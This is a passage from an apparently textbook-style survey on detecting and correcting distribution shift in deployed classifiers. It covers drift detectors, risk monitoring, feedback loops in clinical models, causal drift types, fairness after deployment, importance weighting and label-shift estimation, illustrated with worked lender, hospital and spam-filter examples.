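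Ackerman and colleagues apply a related method, the change point model, to the confidence of a classifier's predictions, so it needs no labels. The method also tries every cut, but it can compare whole distributions instead of averages. Its threshold changes over time so that, if there has been no false alarm so far, the chance of one at each step stays constant. The cut with the largest difference estimates when the change began, and the lender can check that date against its own launches and price changes.

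Even if a detection method limits the rate of false alarms at each step, they can accumulate over a long stream. A method that raises one false alarm per 100 cases may look good in a short experiment, but a lender with 5,000 applicants would get about 50 every month.

### Raising an alarm only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether risk has risen by more than the deployer can tolerate. Their method works as follows:

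1. Choose a loss with a fixed maximum and a tolerance, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate.
2. From labelled cases collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
3. As each new label arrives, calculate a lower confidence bound on the average risk since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

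The lower bound in step 3 comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds over time that all hold together with a stated probability. If the bounds in steps 2 and 3 each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the lender checks. This guarantee holds however the distribution changes, provided the cases are independent.

In the lender's test of 10,000 borrowers, the flagging rule had an error rate of 18.8%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 20.2% on the true error rate, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 25.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which are tighter and allow earlier detection.

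They tested the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. Blurring the image or drawing a zigzag across it looks worse but did not consistently cause an alarm.

The test can be slow if the classifier works well for a long time before it fails, because the average still includes all the earlier cases. Suppose the lender's error rate stays at 18.8% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 34.6%. Even with no statistical uncertainty, it takes almost 7,000 more cases for the average to pass 25.2%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a fresh test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is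 then at least 1/δ steps, which is only 20 if δ is 5%, so the lender would need a much smaller δ. Shekhar and Ramdas, in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), show that their own method detects larger rises in loss with a shorter expected delay.

A rise in risk also doesn't mean a better classifier exists. When the lender's error rate rose to 34.6% after it opened branches in a poorer district, its rule was still the best available under the ten-to-one losses, so retraining on the same features would not have helped.

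### Detecting failure with few labels or none

A test of risk needs labels, and the lender may have only a few recent ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas by using a second model to guess the missing labels. In its basic form, their estimate is

risk = average guessed loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases.

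Suppose a second model guesses the labels of 1,500 unlabelled cases, and its guesses imply that the classifier's error rate is 22%. On 100 labelled cases, its guesses imply 20%, but the true rate is 25%. The guesses understate the error rate by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 27%. The correction removes the bias however bad the second model is, and if that model is good, the estimate varies less than one based on the labelled cases alone.

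In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images at each step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the version that used only the labelled images. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering exam questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the new method and step 530 with labelled data alone. These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a generous false alarm rate of up to 25%. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A lender that wants to monitor all applicants but learns only how approved ones repay doesn't meet this condition.

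Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use no new labels at all. Their method, D3M, looks for cases on which several models that fit the training data equally well would disagree. Its classifier produces a range of plausible scores for each case as well as a main prediction. The method then has two stages:

1. Before deployment, draw a random batch of held-out cases and many alternative sets of predictions for it. Record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the main predictions. Repeat this for many batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
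2. After deployment, calculate the same number for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the earlier batches.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a shift was known to make the model worse.

| Dataset | Failures detected with 10 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, across hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 74% |
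| Tissue images, across hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The best earlier method, Detectron, detected 82%, 83% and 96% with 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to train more models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart disease data.

In a test on data from hospital wards, a model trained on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later years. D3M raised few alarms about this harmless shift. When the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then used on older ones, its performance fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the strongest alternatives.

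D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the distribution changes, because it has no data on new outcomes. If light users of credit start defaulting at 12% but the applicants look the same, the disagreement between models stays the same too. Other methods without labels have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantees assume the model's predicted probabilities are accurate, which is hard to check without labels. A lender can use these methods as an early warning while it waits for repayments, but the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that default rates have stayed the same.

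### How a response escapes detection

All these methods need a reference period, but people can begin responding on the day the new model launches, leaving no period when the model was in use and they had not yet begun to respond. If the lender uses its first three months under the new prices as the reference, the default rate in those months is already 8.4%, so later months will match it and the methods will not detect a change. Data from before the launch would show the rise, but not whether the prices caused it.

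Other responses are gradual, as when advice about paying down credit cards spreads from one applicant to the next. Suppose this reduces the share of heavy users by half a percentage point a week, from 40% to 20% over 40 weeks. A lender that compares 1,000 applicants each week with 1,000 from the week before has only about a 6% chance of an alarm, because the reference moves along with the population. The chance would be 5% if nothing were changing. If the lender keeps the first week as a fixed reference, the gap reaches 10 points after 20 weeks, and detection is almost certain. ADWIN falls between these two methods because its window keeps old cases until it finds a change.

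A fixed reference also causes alarms about seasonal changes and growth that the lender already knows about. The lender can keep both kinds of reference, as long as it accounts for the extra tests when it sets its false-alarm rate. Monitoring the classifier's errors instead of the features doesn't avoid the problem, because the lender's actions may have changed the outcomes it uses as labels.

### What it takes to find the cause

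Most methods for correcting a degraded model ignore the cause of the degradation, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025). Some detectors do identify the features involved. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, by Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), compares how much each feature reduces the model's risk in an older and a newer window of data. This method can indicate that credit use has become less informative, but not whether applicants are gaming the rule or the economy has changed.

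Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify shifts by what has changed in the process that produces the data. They describe this process with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. In the model's diagram, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

| Type of drift | What changes | Example at the lender |
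|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of a variable with no causes in the diagram | New branches attract younger borrowers |
| Endogenous | How a variable depends on its causes | People with the same income start paying down their cards before they apply |
| Target | How the outcome depends on its causes | A new bankruptcy law makes the same borrowers default more often |
| Confounder | A variable that affects both a feature and the outcome | More borrowers have insecure jobs, which lead to both heavy credit use and default |
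| Structural | Which variables are causes of which | The lender starts setting prices by its forecast, so the forecast becomes a cause of default |

"Exogenous drift" here refers to a variable's place in the diagram, so it differs from an exogenous shift. If the lender's new prices attract younger borrowers, a diagram that omits the lender would show this change as exogenous drift, even though the borrowers are responding to the prices.

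Which monitors can detect a change depends on the type of drift. Target drift leaves the distribution of features unchanged as long as the outcome doesn't cause any of them, which is why feature tests missed the effect of the bankruptcy law. In endogenous drift, the chance of the outcome given its direct causes stays the same, although its relation to other features may change. Confounder drift can change the relation between credit use and default even if the effect of credit use on people with equally secure jobs stays the same. If the lender doesn't record job security, it can't use its ordinary records to distinguish this from a change in how credit use affects default.

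A fault in the lender's own systems can produce the same shift in the data as a change in the population. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because users are listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But it may also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros, which does not make those users any more likely to cancel.

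The service can estimate how well its model performs by reproducing the shift on old, labelled data, but it has to know which kind of shift to reproduce. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old users who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way users are recorded has changed, so it matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of shift and measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score.

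| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right and otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording what happens inside the data pipeline, for example by marking each failed match. Engineers can then reproduce the known faults and the population change together on the old data to estimate both current performance and how much each repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the faults from the population change generally improved both estimates. The approach covers only the parts of the pipeline that engineers monitor, and old outcomes can't show how people would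 behave under a decision that nobody had faced before.

The lender therefore needs several kinds of evidence to explain a rise in defaults. Suppose it forecast a default rate of 6%, but 9.9% of borrowers default. It first checks a sample of records against the original documents and finds no recording errors. It then finds that heavy users have gone from 20% to 30% of borrowers. At the old default rates of 18% for heavy users and 3% for others, this mix would give 7.5%, so the change in mix accounts for 1.5 points of the 3.9-point gap. Finally, it checks a randomly chosen group that it kept on the old flat rate and finds that 8.1% defaulted. Something other than the new prices therefore added 0.6 points, and the prices added the remaining 1.8.

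The extra heavy users may have come because of the new branches, or because the lender's new prices suited them better than its competitors' did. The lender still can't tell which from the flat-rate group, because it chose that group at random from people who had already come.

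## Judging accuracy when predictions change the outcomes

More defaults than forecast are bad news for a lender whatever the cause, but fewer readmissions than forecast can mean that a hospital used correct predictions well. Suppose the readmission model in Fybish and Susnjak's example flags 1,000 patients whose true risk of returning within 30 days is 40%, and staff phone each of them and arrange an early appointment. This follow-up halves the risk, so 200 patients return instead of the predicted 400. The predictions were correct and helped prevent 200 readmissions, but when compared with the hospital's records, the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

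The model also seems to have become worse at distinguishing patients who return from those who don't, which medical researchers call discrimination. They usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. For a model that only flags or doesn't flag, the AUC is the average of the share of returning patients it flags and the share of other patients it leaves unflagged. Suppose the hospital also discharges 4,000 unflagged patients, 10% of whom return. Without follow-up, the model flags 400 of the 800 patients who return and leaves 3,600 of the other 4,200 unflagged, for an AUC of 0.68. With follow-up, it flags 200 of the 600 who return and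 leaves 3,600 of the other 4,400 unflagged, and the AUC falls to 0.58.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure never drops, the warning looks like a false alarm. Models that lead to the most effective treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy, and doctors may stop using them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations, because low accuracy with high adherence could be a sign of success. However, a model that had overstated the risk from the start would produce the same combination.

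### When a harmful model looks accurate

A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and keep a harmful model because its predictions come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help.

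Suppose 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 1,000 have fast-growing ones. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, 200 more of them die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71.

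Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting:

- The old policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one.
- The new policy treats patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The model uses one feature with two values, so treatment changes for only one of two groups.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

A model can be called self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if deployment makes a group's outcomes worse. If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling whatever its AUC was on past data, so a good validation result does not rule this out.

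A rise in AUC means the gap between the two groups' outcomes has widened. Since treatment changed for only one group, either the patients with the better outlook did even better or those with the worse outlook did even worse. Which happened depends on the old policy.

| What the model predicts | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and likely cases get treatment | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
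| A good outcome, and likely cases get treatment | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, and likely cases get treatment | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, and likely cases get treatment | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the readmission model in the bottom one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. But few real cases fit the table exactly, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before any model is deployed, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without a proper trial.

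### Approving a model because it stays accurate

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The readmission model could have stayed calibrated only if the follow-up had no effect on readmissions. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

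The theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts, so "useless" is too strong. Suppose a better model had led the centre to stop radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60%, so the model would have stayed calibrated, but 1,000 patients would have avoided the side effects. In models with more features, opposite effects can also cancel out among patients with the same score. Still, if a model stays calibrated after launch, that is a reason to ask whether it has changed anything, and it is poor evidence that patients are better off.

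Regulators have given this little attention, according to two papers from 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring medical models after launch. In the published version of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues write that the American guidance seems to focus on predictive performance and that the European agency recommends monitoring only predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect performance. A regulator who looked only at the AUC could approve the radiotherapy model and withdraw the readmission model. Both papers use constructed examples, which show that this can happen but not how often it does.

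Some decisions leave no evidence of whether the prediction behind them was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss comatose patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and then withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway. The records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from either.

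*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and none for patients with poor predictions if doctors withdraw treatment from all of them.

### What the hospital wants to know

"Is the model still accurate?" can refer to different quantities, and ordinary records reveal only one of them.

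| Quantity | In the readmission example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome under usual care | 40% of flagged patients return if nobody follows them up | Whether the predictions are right |
| Outcome under the current policy | 20% of flagged patients return | How many beds and staff to plan for |
| Benefit of using the model | The number of readmissions the hospital avoids by having the model | Whether to keep the model |

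The benefit of using the model differs from the benefit of follow-up. Follow-up prevents 200 readmissions among the 1,000 flagged patients. But if doctors would have followed up 300 of these patients without the model, the model adds only the other 700 follow-ups and prevents 140 readmissions. The benefit also depends on whether high-risk patients are the ones treatment helps. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, which may be futile for some patients at high risk of death and valuable for others at equally high risk.

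Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both recommend measuring a model's benefit with a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors, wards or hospitals and withholds it from others. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who has learned from the model's predictions for some patients may change how they treat the rest.

Such trials need many patients. In the example, 12% of all 5,000 patients return when doctors have the model and 14.8% when they don't. A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, if the patients' outcomes are independent. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs twice as many. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials can also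 take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Estimating the risk under usual care

The easiest way to estimate the risk without follow-up is to look at the flagged patients who didn't receive it, but the estimate will be too low if staff gave priority to the patients at highest risk. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flagged patients are frail, with a 50% risk under usual care, and the other half have a 30% risk, so the average is still 40%. Staff follow up 90% of the frail patients and 50% of the others. That leaves 50 frail patients without follow-up, of whom 25 return, and 250 others, of whom 75 return. In total, 100 of these 300 patients return, so the estimate is 33% instead of 40%.

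Weighting by the chance of treatment corrects this, much as weighting corrected the police's patrol records. Here the weight is the inverse of the chance that a patient goes untreated. That chance is 10% for frail patients and 50% for the others, so the estimated number of readmissions without any follow-up is

25 / 0.10 + 75 / 0.50 = 250 + 150 = 400,

or 40% of the 1,000. The method requires two assumptions. One, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, just as the patrol correction required some patrols in both areas. The other, conditional exchangeability, is that staff choose whom to treat using only recorded facts, apart from reasons unrelated to the outcome. If they notice frailty at the bedside but don't record it, the hospital can't calculate the right weights and has no way to tell from its records that they are wrong.

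A hold-out group makes both assumptions true by design. The hospital picks some flagged patients at random, records their predictions and doesn't follow them up. With 100 such patients, the standard error of the estimated risk is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 30% to 50%. Since follow-up would have lowered their risk from 40% to 20%, withholding it costs about 20 extra readmissions. Halving the standard error takes 400 patients and about 80 extra readmissions.

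| Method | Estimate of the 40% risk | Standard error | Extra readmissions | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients only | 33% | 2.7 points | None | Untreated patients have the same risk as the rest |
| Weighting by the chance of treatment | 40% | 3.8 points | None | Every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated, and staff's reasons are on record |
| Hold-out group of 100 | 40% | 4.9 points | About 20 | Staff keep to the random assignment |

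In this example, only the estimate with the smallest standard error is wrong, so a small standard error is no evidence that a method suits the data. Weighting is better than the hold-out group here only because the example guarantees that weighting's assumptions hold.

A hospital may not need a precise estimate. If it only wants to know whether the 20% readmission rate means that the model is wrong or that follow-up works, it can test whether untreated patients return more often than 20% of the time. If their true risk is 40%, a hold-out group of about 40 patients has roughly an 80% chance of showing this, with about 8 extra readmissions. There can be fewer extra readmissions when follow-up is scarce. If staff can phone only 900 of the 1,000 patients, choosing the other 100 by lottery gives the hospital a hold-out group without reducing the number of calls, though some high-risk patients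 miss a call they would otherwise have received.

Hiding the prediction is a different experiment from withholding follow-up. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, mention randomly withholding the model's recommendation from some patients' doctors, where this is ethical. If doctors still follow up 30% of these patients on their own initiative, 34% of the whole group return. When doctors have the prediction, 20% return, so using the model lowers the return rate by 14 percentage points. This comparison doesn't give the 40% risk under usual care. Hiding predictions is easier to defend than forbidding follow-up, because doctors can still help any patient they are worried about.

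### Monitoring the risk as conditions change

These methods estimate the risk at one time, but a hospital also needs to know when that risk changes. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper starts from TREWS, a system that predicts septic shock. TREWS estimates a patient's risk under standard care, but its alerts made doctors order antibiotics more often and sooner. Nobody can observe how the patients who received antibiotics would have fared under standard care. Feng and colleagues ask under what conditions a hospital can monitor only the untreated patients and still get valid alarms.

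They propose monitoring outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, instead of an overall error rate. This works if doctors' treatment choices depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It also works if the choices depend on unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. In the frailty example, 33% of untreated flagged patients return, about 7 points below the true risk. If the figure rises to 43% the next year and staff choose patients in the same way, the true risk has risen from 40% to 50%, so the hospital measures the change correctly even though both of its figures are too low.

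Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes since each possible starting date. They raise an alarm when the largest of these totals passes a limit. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when few cases were available to set the starting level, but it approached the intended 10% as the number of cases grew.

Detection was slower when doctors relied heavily on the model and when risk rose most among high-risk patients, because almost all of these patients got treatment and dropped out of the monitored group. A sudden change in doctors' choices could also hide a change in risk. In the worst case, when both changes happened at once, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

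Feng and colleagues also tested the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, and monitored it from December 2019. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart indicated that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. This is evidence that the method can detect a real shift. But no doctor had used the model's predictions, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when doctors respond to them.

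Readmission is the case study in Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their model predicts each patient's outcome both with a follow-up appointment and without one. The causal quantity they monitor is

Pr(Y(a) = v | the model predicts v under a).

Here a is 1 for follow-up and 0 for none, v is 1 for readmission and 0 for no readmission, and Y(a) is the patient's outcome under a. When v is 1, this is the positive predictive value, the share of predicted readmissions that would occur if every such patient received a. When v is 0, it is the negative predictive value. If doctors tend to treat the patients with high predicted risks, the positive predictive value in the hospital's records is too low and the negative predictive value is too high.

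Feng and colleagues compare three standards that a monitor could enforce, from the easiest to interpret to the strictest:

1. The average predictive values stay above fixed limits.
2. The predictive values stay above limits within named groups of patients.
3. No group's predicted risks are more extreme than its true risks by more than a set tolerance.

The monitor can check each standard with ordinary records or with data in which who gets follow-up is partly random. With ordinary records, checking standards 1 and 2 requires weighting and both of its assumptions, and the hospital must spend a period before monitoring begins learning how staff choose patients. Standard 3 needs no weights, because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received. The records must still include the reasons for treatment, and the check is less likely to detect a change among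 patients who rarely get the relevant treatment.

In a case study using only simulated patients, Feng and colleagues changed the patients' true risks by 10 or 20 percentage points, with or without follow-up, for everyone or for one of two subgroups. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, though partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model came into use. In other cases, it was among the slowest.

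Methods enforcing standard 3 detected changes most reliably among those that accounted for treatment. Randomised data helped detect changes in outcomes under the less common treatment, but slowed detection of changes under the more common one because fewer patients then received it. Feng and colleagues consider standard 3 with ordinary records a reasonable choice for this case, although an alarm can mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

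They also list biases that these methods don't address. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model earlier rated that patient high-risk. This would make the predictions look better than they are, and what counts as a readmission would depend on the model.

### When fairness measures change after launch

Many measures of fairness compare a model's accuracy between groups, so a response that changes the measured accuracy can change them too. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that this can happen even if the population is the same before and after launch and only the decisions change. They consider three common standards. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equality of predictive values requires predictions to come true equally often in each group. Equalised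 odds requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. Demographic parity still holds after launch because it doesn't involve outcomes, but a model that meets either of the other standards in training may violate it in use.

Suppose the hospital's flagged English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients both have a 40% risk of returning under usual care. Staff reach 90% of the English speakers but only 50% of the Spanish speakers, and follow-up halves the risk for those reached in either group. Then 22% of the English speakers return, compared with 30% of the Spanish speakers. Measured by positive predictive value, the model now seems less accurate for English speakers because more of them got help, even though it predicted the risk under usual care equally well for both groups.

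Mishler and Dalmasso simulate a similar effect with home loans. Their model uses only income to predict who will become a homeowner, and its predictive values are equal for two groups when they train it. Lenders then approve more loans for low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, whom the model had predicted would not buy a home, and more of them buy one as a result. On the paper's figures, raising the approval rate for these applicants from 30% to 90% would lower the negative predictive value for their group from 55% to 24%, while the other group's stays at 55%. The model therefore looks less fair by this measure as lenders do more to help the disadvantaged group.

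Mishler and Dalmasso therefore argue for measuring fairness by the outcomes people would have had under one fixed decision, such as no loan or no follow-up. These measures don't change when the decisions do, but estimating them requires a hold-out group or the assumptions behind weighting. They also can't reveal unequal treatment. In the hospital example, the model passes because the risk under usual care is 40% in both groups. Flagged Spanish speakers still return more often because staff reach fewer of them. To find that problem, the hospital has to compare how often each group receives follow-up.

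## Correcting a classifier for a changed population

A lender could retrain an outdated classifier on new repayment records, but borrowers may take a year to repay or default. Until then, the lender has only its old labelled cases and the features of its new applicants. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example of why these can't be enough. If every animal we used to call a cat is now called a dog, and the pictures stay the same, unlabelled pictures contain no sign of the change. Any correction that avoids new labels has to assume that some part of the old distribution still holds. To choose a correction, a deployer needs to know which part people's response has left unchanged.

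### Importance weighting

Suppose a company's mail filter flags every message with a link to an unfamiliar site and passes the rest. In the company's labelled records, 80% of messages have such a link, and 5% of these are legitimate messages that the filter flags. Of the 20% without such a link, 20% are spam that the filter misses. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The company then opens a second office that receives fewer links, and the share of all its messages with such a link falls to half. If the chance of spam with and without such a link stays the same, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.

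The company can calculate this figure without labelling any new mail. It weights each old message by how much more common messages of that kind have become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Messages with a link get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and those without get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate in the old records is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%. In general,

risk on the new distribution = average of w(x) × loss over the old distribution.

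Under covariate shift, p(y|x) hasn't changed, so multiplying the old probability of each row, p_old(x) p(y|x), by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) gives its new probability, p_new(x) p(y|x). Shimodaira proposed training with these weights in 2000. They help most when a model is too simple to fit every kind of case well, because they make it fit the kinds that are now common.

With many features, the company can't count the messages of each kind. Dive into Deep Learning gives a procedure that estimates the weights with a second classifier:

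1. Take equal numbers of old and new cases, and mark each one as old or new.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell old from new. Its score for a case, h(x), is the logarithm of the odds that the case is new.
3. Give each old case the weight exp(h(x)), up to some maximum.
4. Train the main classifier on the old cases with these weights.

The procedure requires every kind of new case to have some chance of appearing among the old ones. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients but took its healthy samples from university students. No weighting could correct for this, because the data included no healthy older men.

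Large weights also make the result unstable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes weighted training as unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples. A common check, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) connects to the variance of the weighted loss, is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

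The effective sample size for 1,000 of the company's old messages is 640. If only 1% of those messages had no link, ten messages would have to represent half of the new mail, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

A deployer can reduce the instability by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the company's effective sample size rises to 900, but its estimated error rate is 10% instead of 12.5%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the deployer doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is.

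### When people have changed their features

Now suppose there is no second office, and the mix becomes half and half because spammers remove the link from 30 of every 100 messages.

| Kind of message | Before, per 100 | After, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Link, spam | 76 | 46 |
| Link, legitimate | 4 | 4 |
| No link, spam | 4 | 34 |
| No link, legitimate | 16 | 16 |

The filter now misses 34 spam messages and wrongly flags 4 legitimate ones, so its error rate is 38%. The weights are still 0.625 and 2.5 and the estimated error rate 12.5%, because the share of messages with links is the same as it was with the second office. The weights correct for the change in p(x), but not for the rise from 20% to 68% in the chance that a message without a link is spam. Retraining with the weights doesn't help either. In the old records, 80% of messages without a link are legitimate, so the retrained filter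 would still pass every message without a link.

Importance weighting can work if people improve instead of gaming the classifier. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studies responses in which people's outcomes change along with their features, so p(y|x) stays the same. One of its examples is a borrower with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt. The classifier penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the borrower uses the savings to pay down the debt. Weighting is valid here if the borrower is now as likely to repay as anyone else with $20,000 of debt and no savings.

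Even then, the weights depend on the deployed model. The lender can estimate them only after people have responded to that model, and if the lender deploys a retrained one, people may respond again and make the weights out of date. Gaming and improvement can also occur together. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which studies how to learn when changing a feature can also change the outcome, describes the result as two interwoven shifts and says current methods are far from usable in real social settings.

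### Label-shift correction

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. The true rate of pneumonia is different, because the model misses some cases and wrongly flags some other patients. But if pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the model's error rates among patients with and without it are also the same, and the clinic can use them to work out the true rate.

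For a classifier that flags or doesn't flag,

share flagged = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence).

Here the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of negatives that it flags. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a bank's fraud detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If it flags 24% of this month's transactions, the prevalence of fraud is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

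With more than two outcomes, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations:

C w = μ.

C is a table of how often each prediction occurred with each true outcome in old labelled data. μ lists how often each prediction occurs in the new data, and w gives each outcome's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. The method works with any classifier whose table C is invertible, even a biased or inaccurate one, provided every outcome in the new data also occurred in the old. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator by 1966.

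A weak classifier makes the estimate imprecise, because the formula divides by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. With 1,000 new transactions, the standard error of the bank's estimate is about 2 percentage points if the detector's error rates are known exactly. It would be about 13 points if the true positive rate were 30% and the false positive rate 20%.

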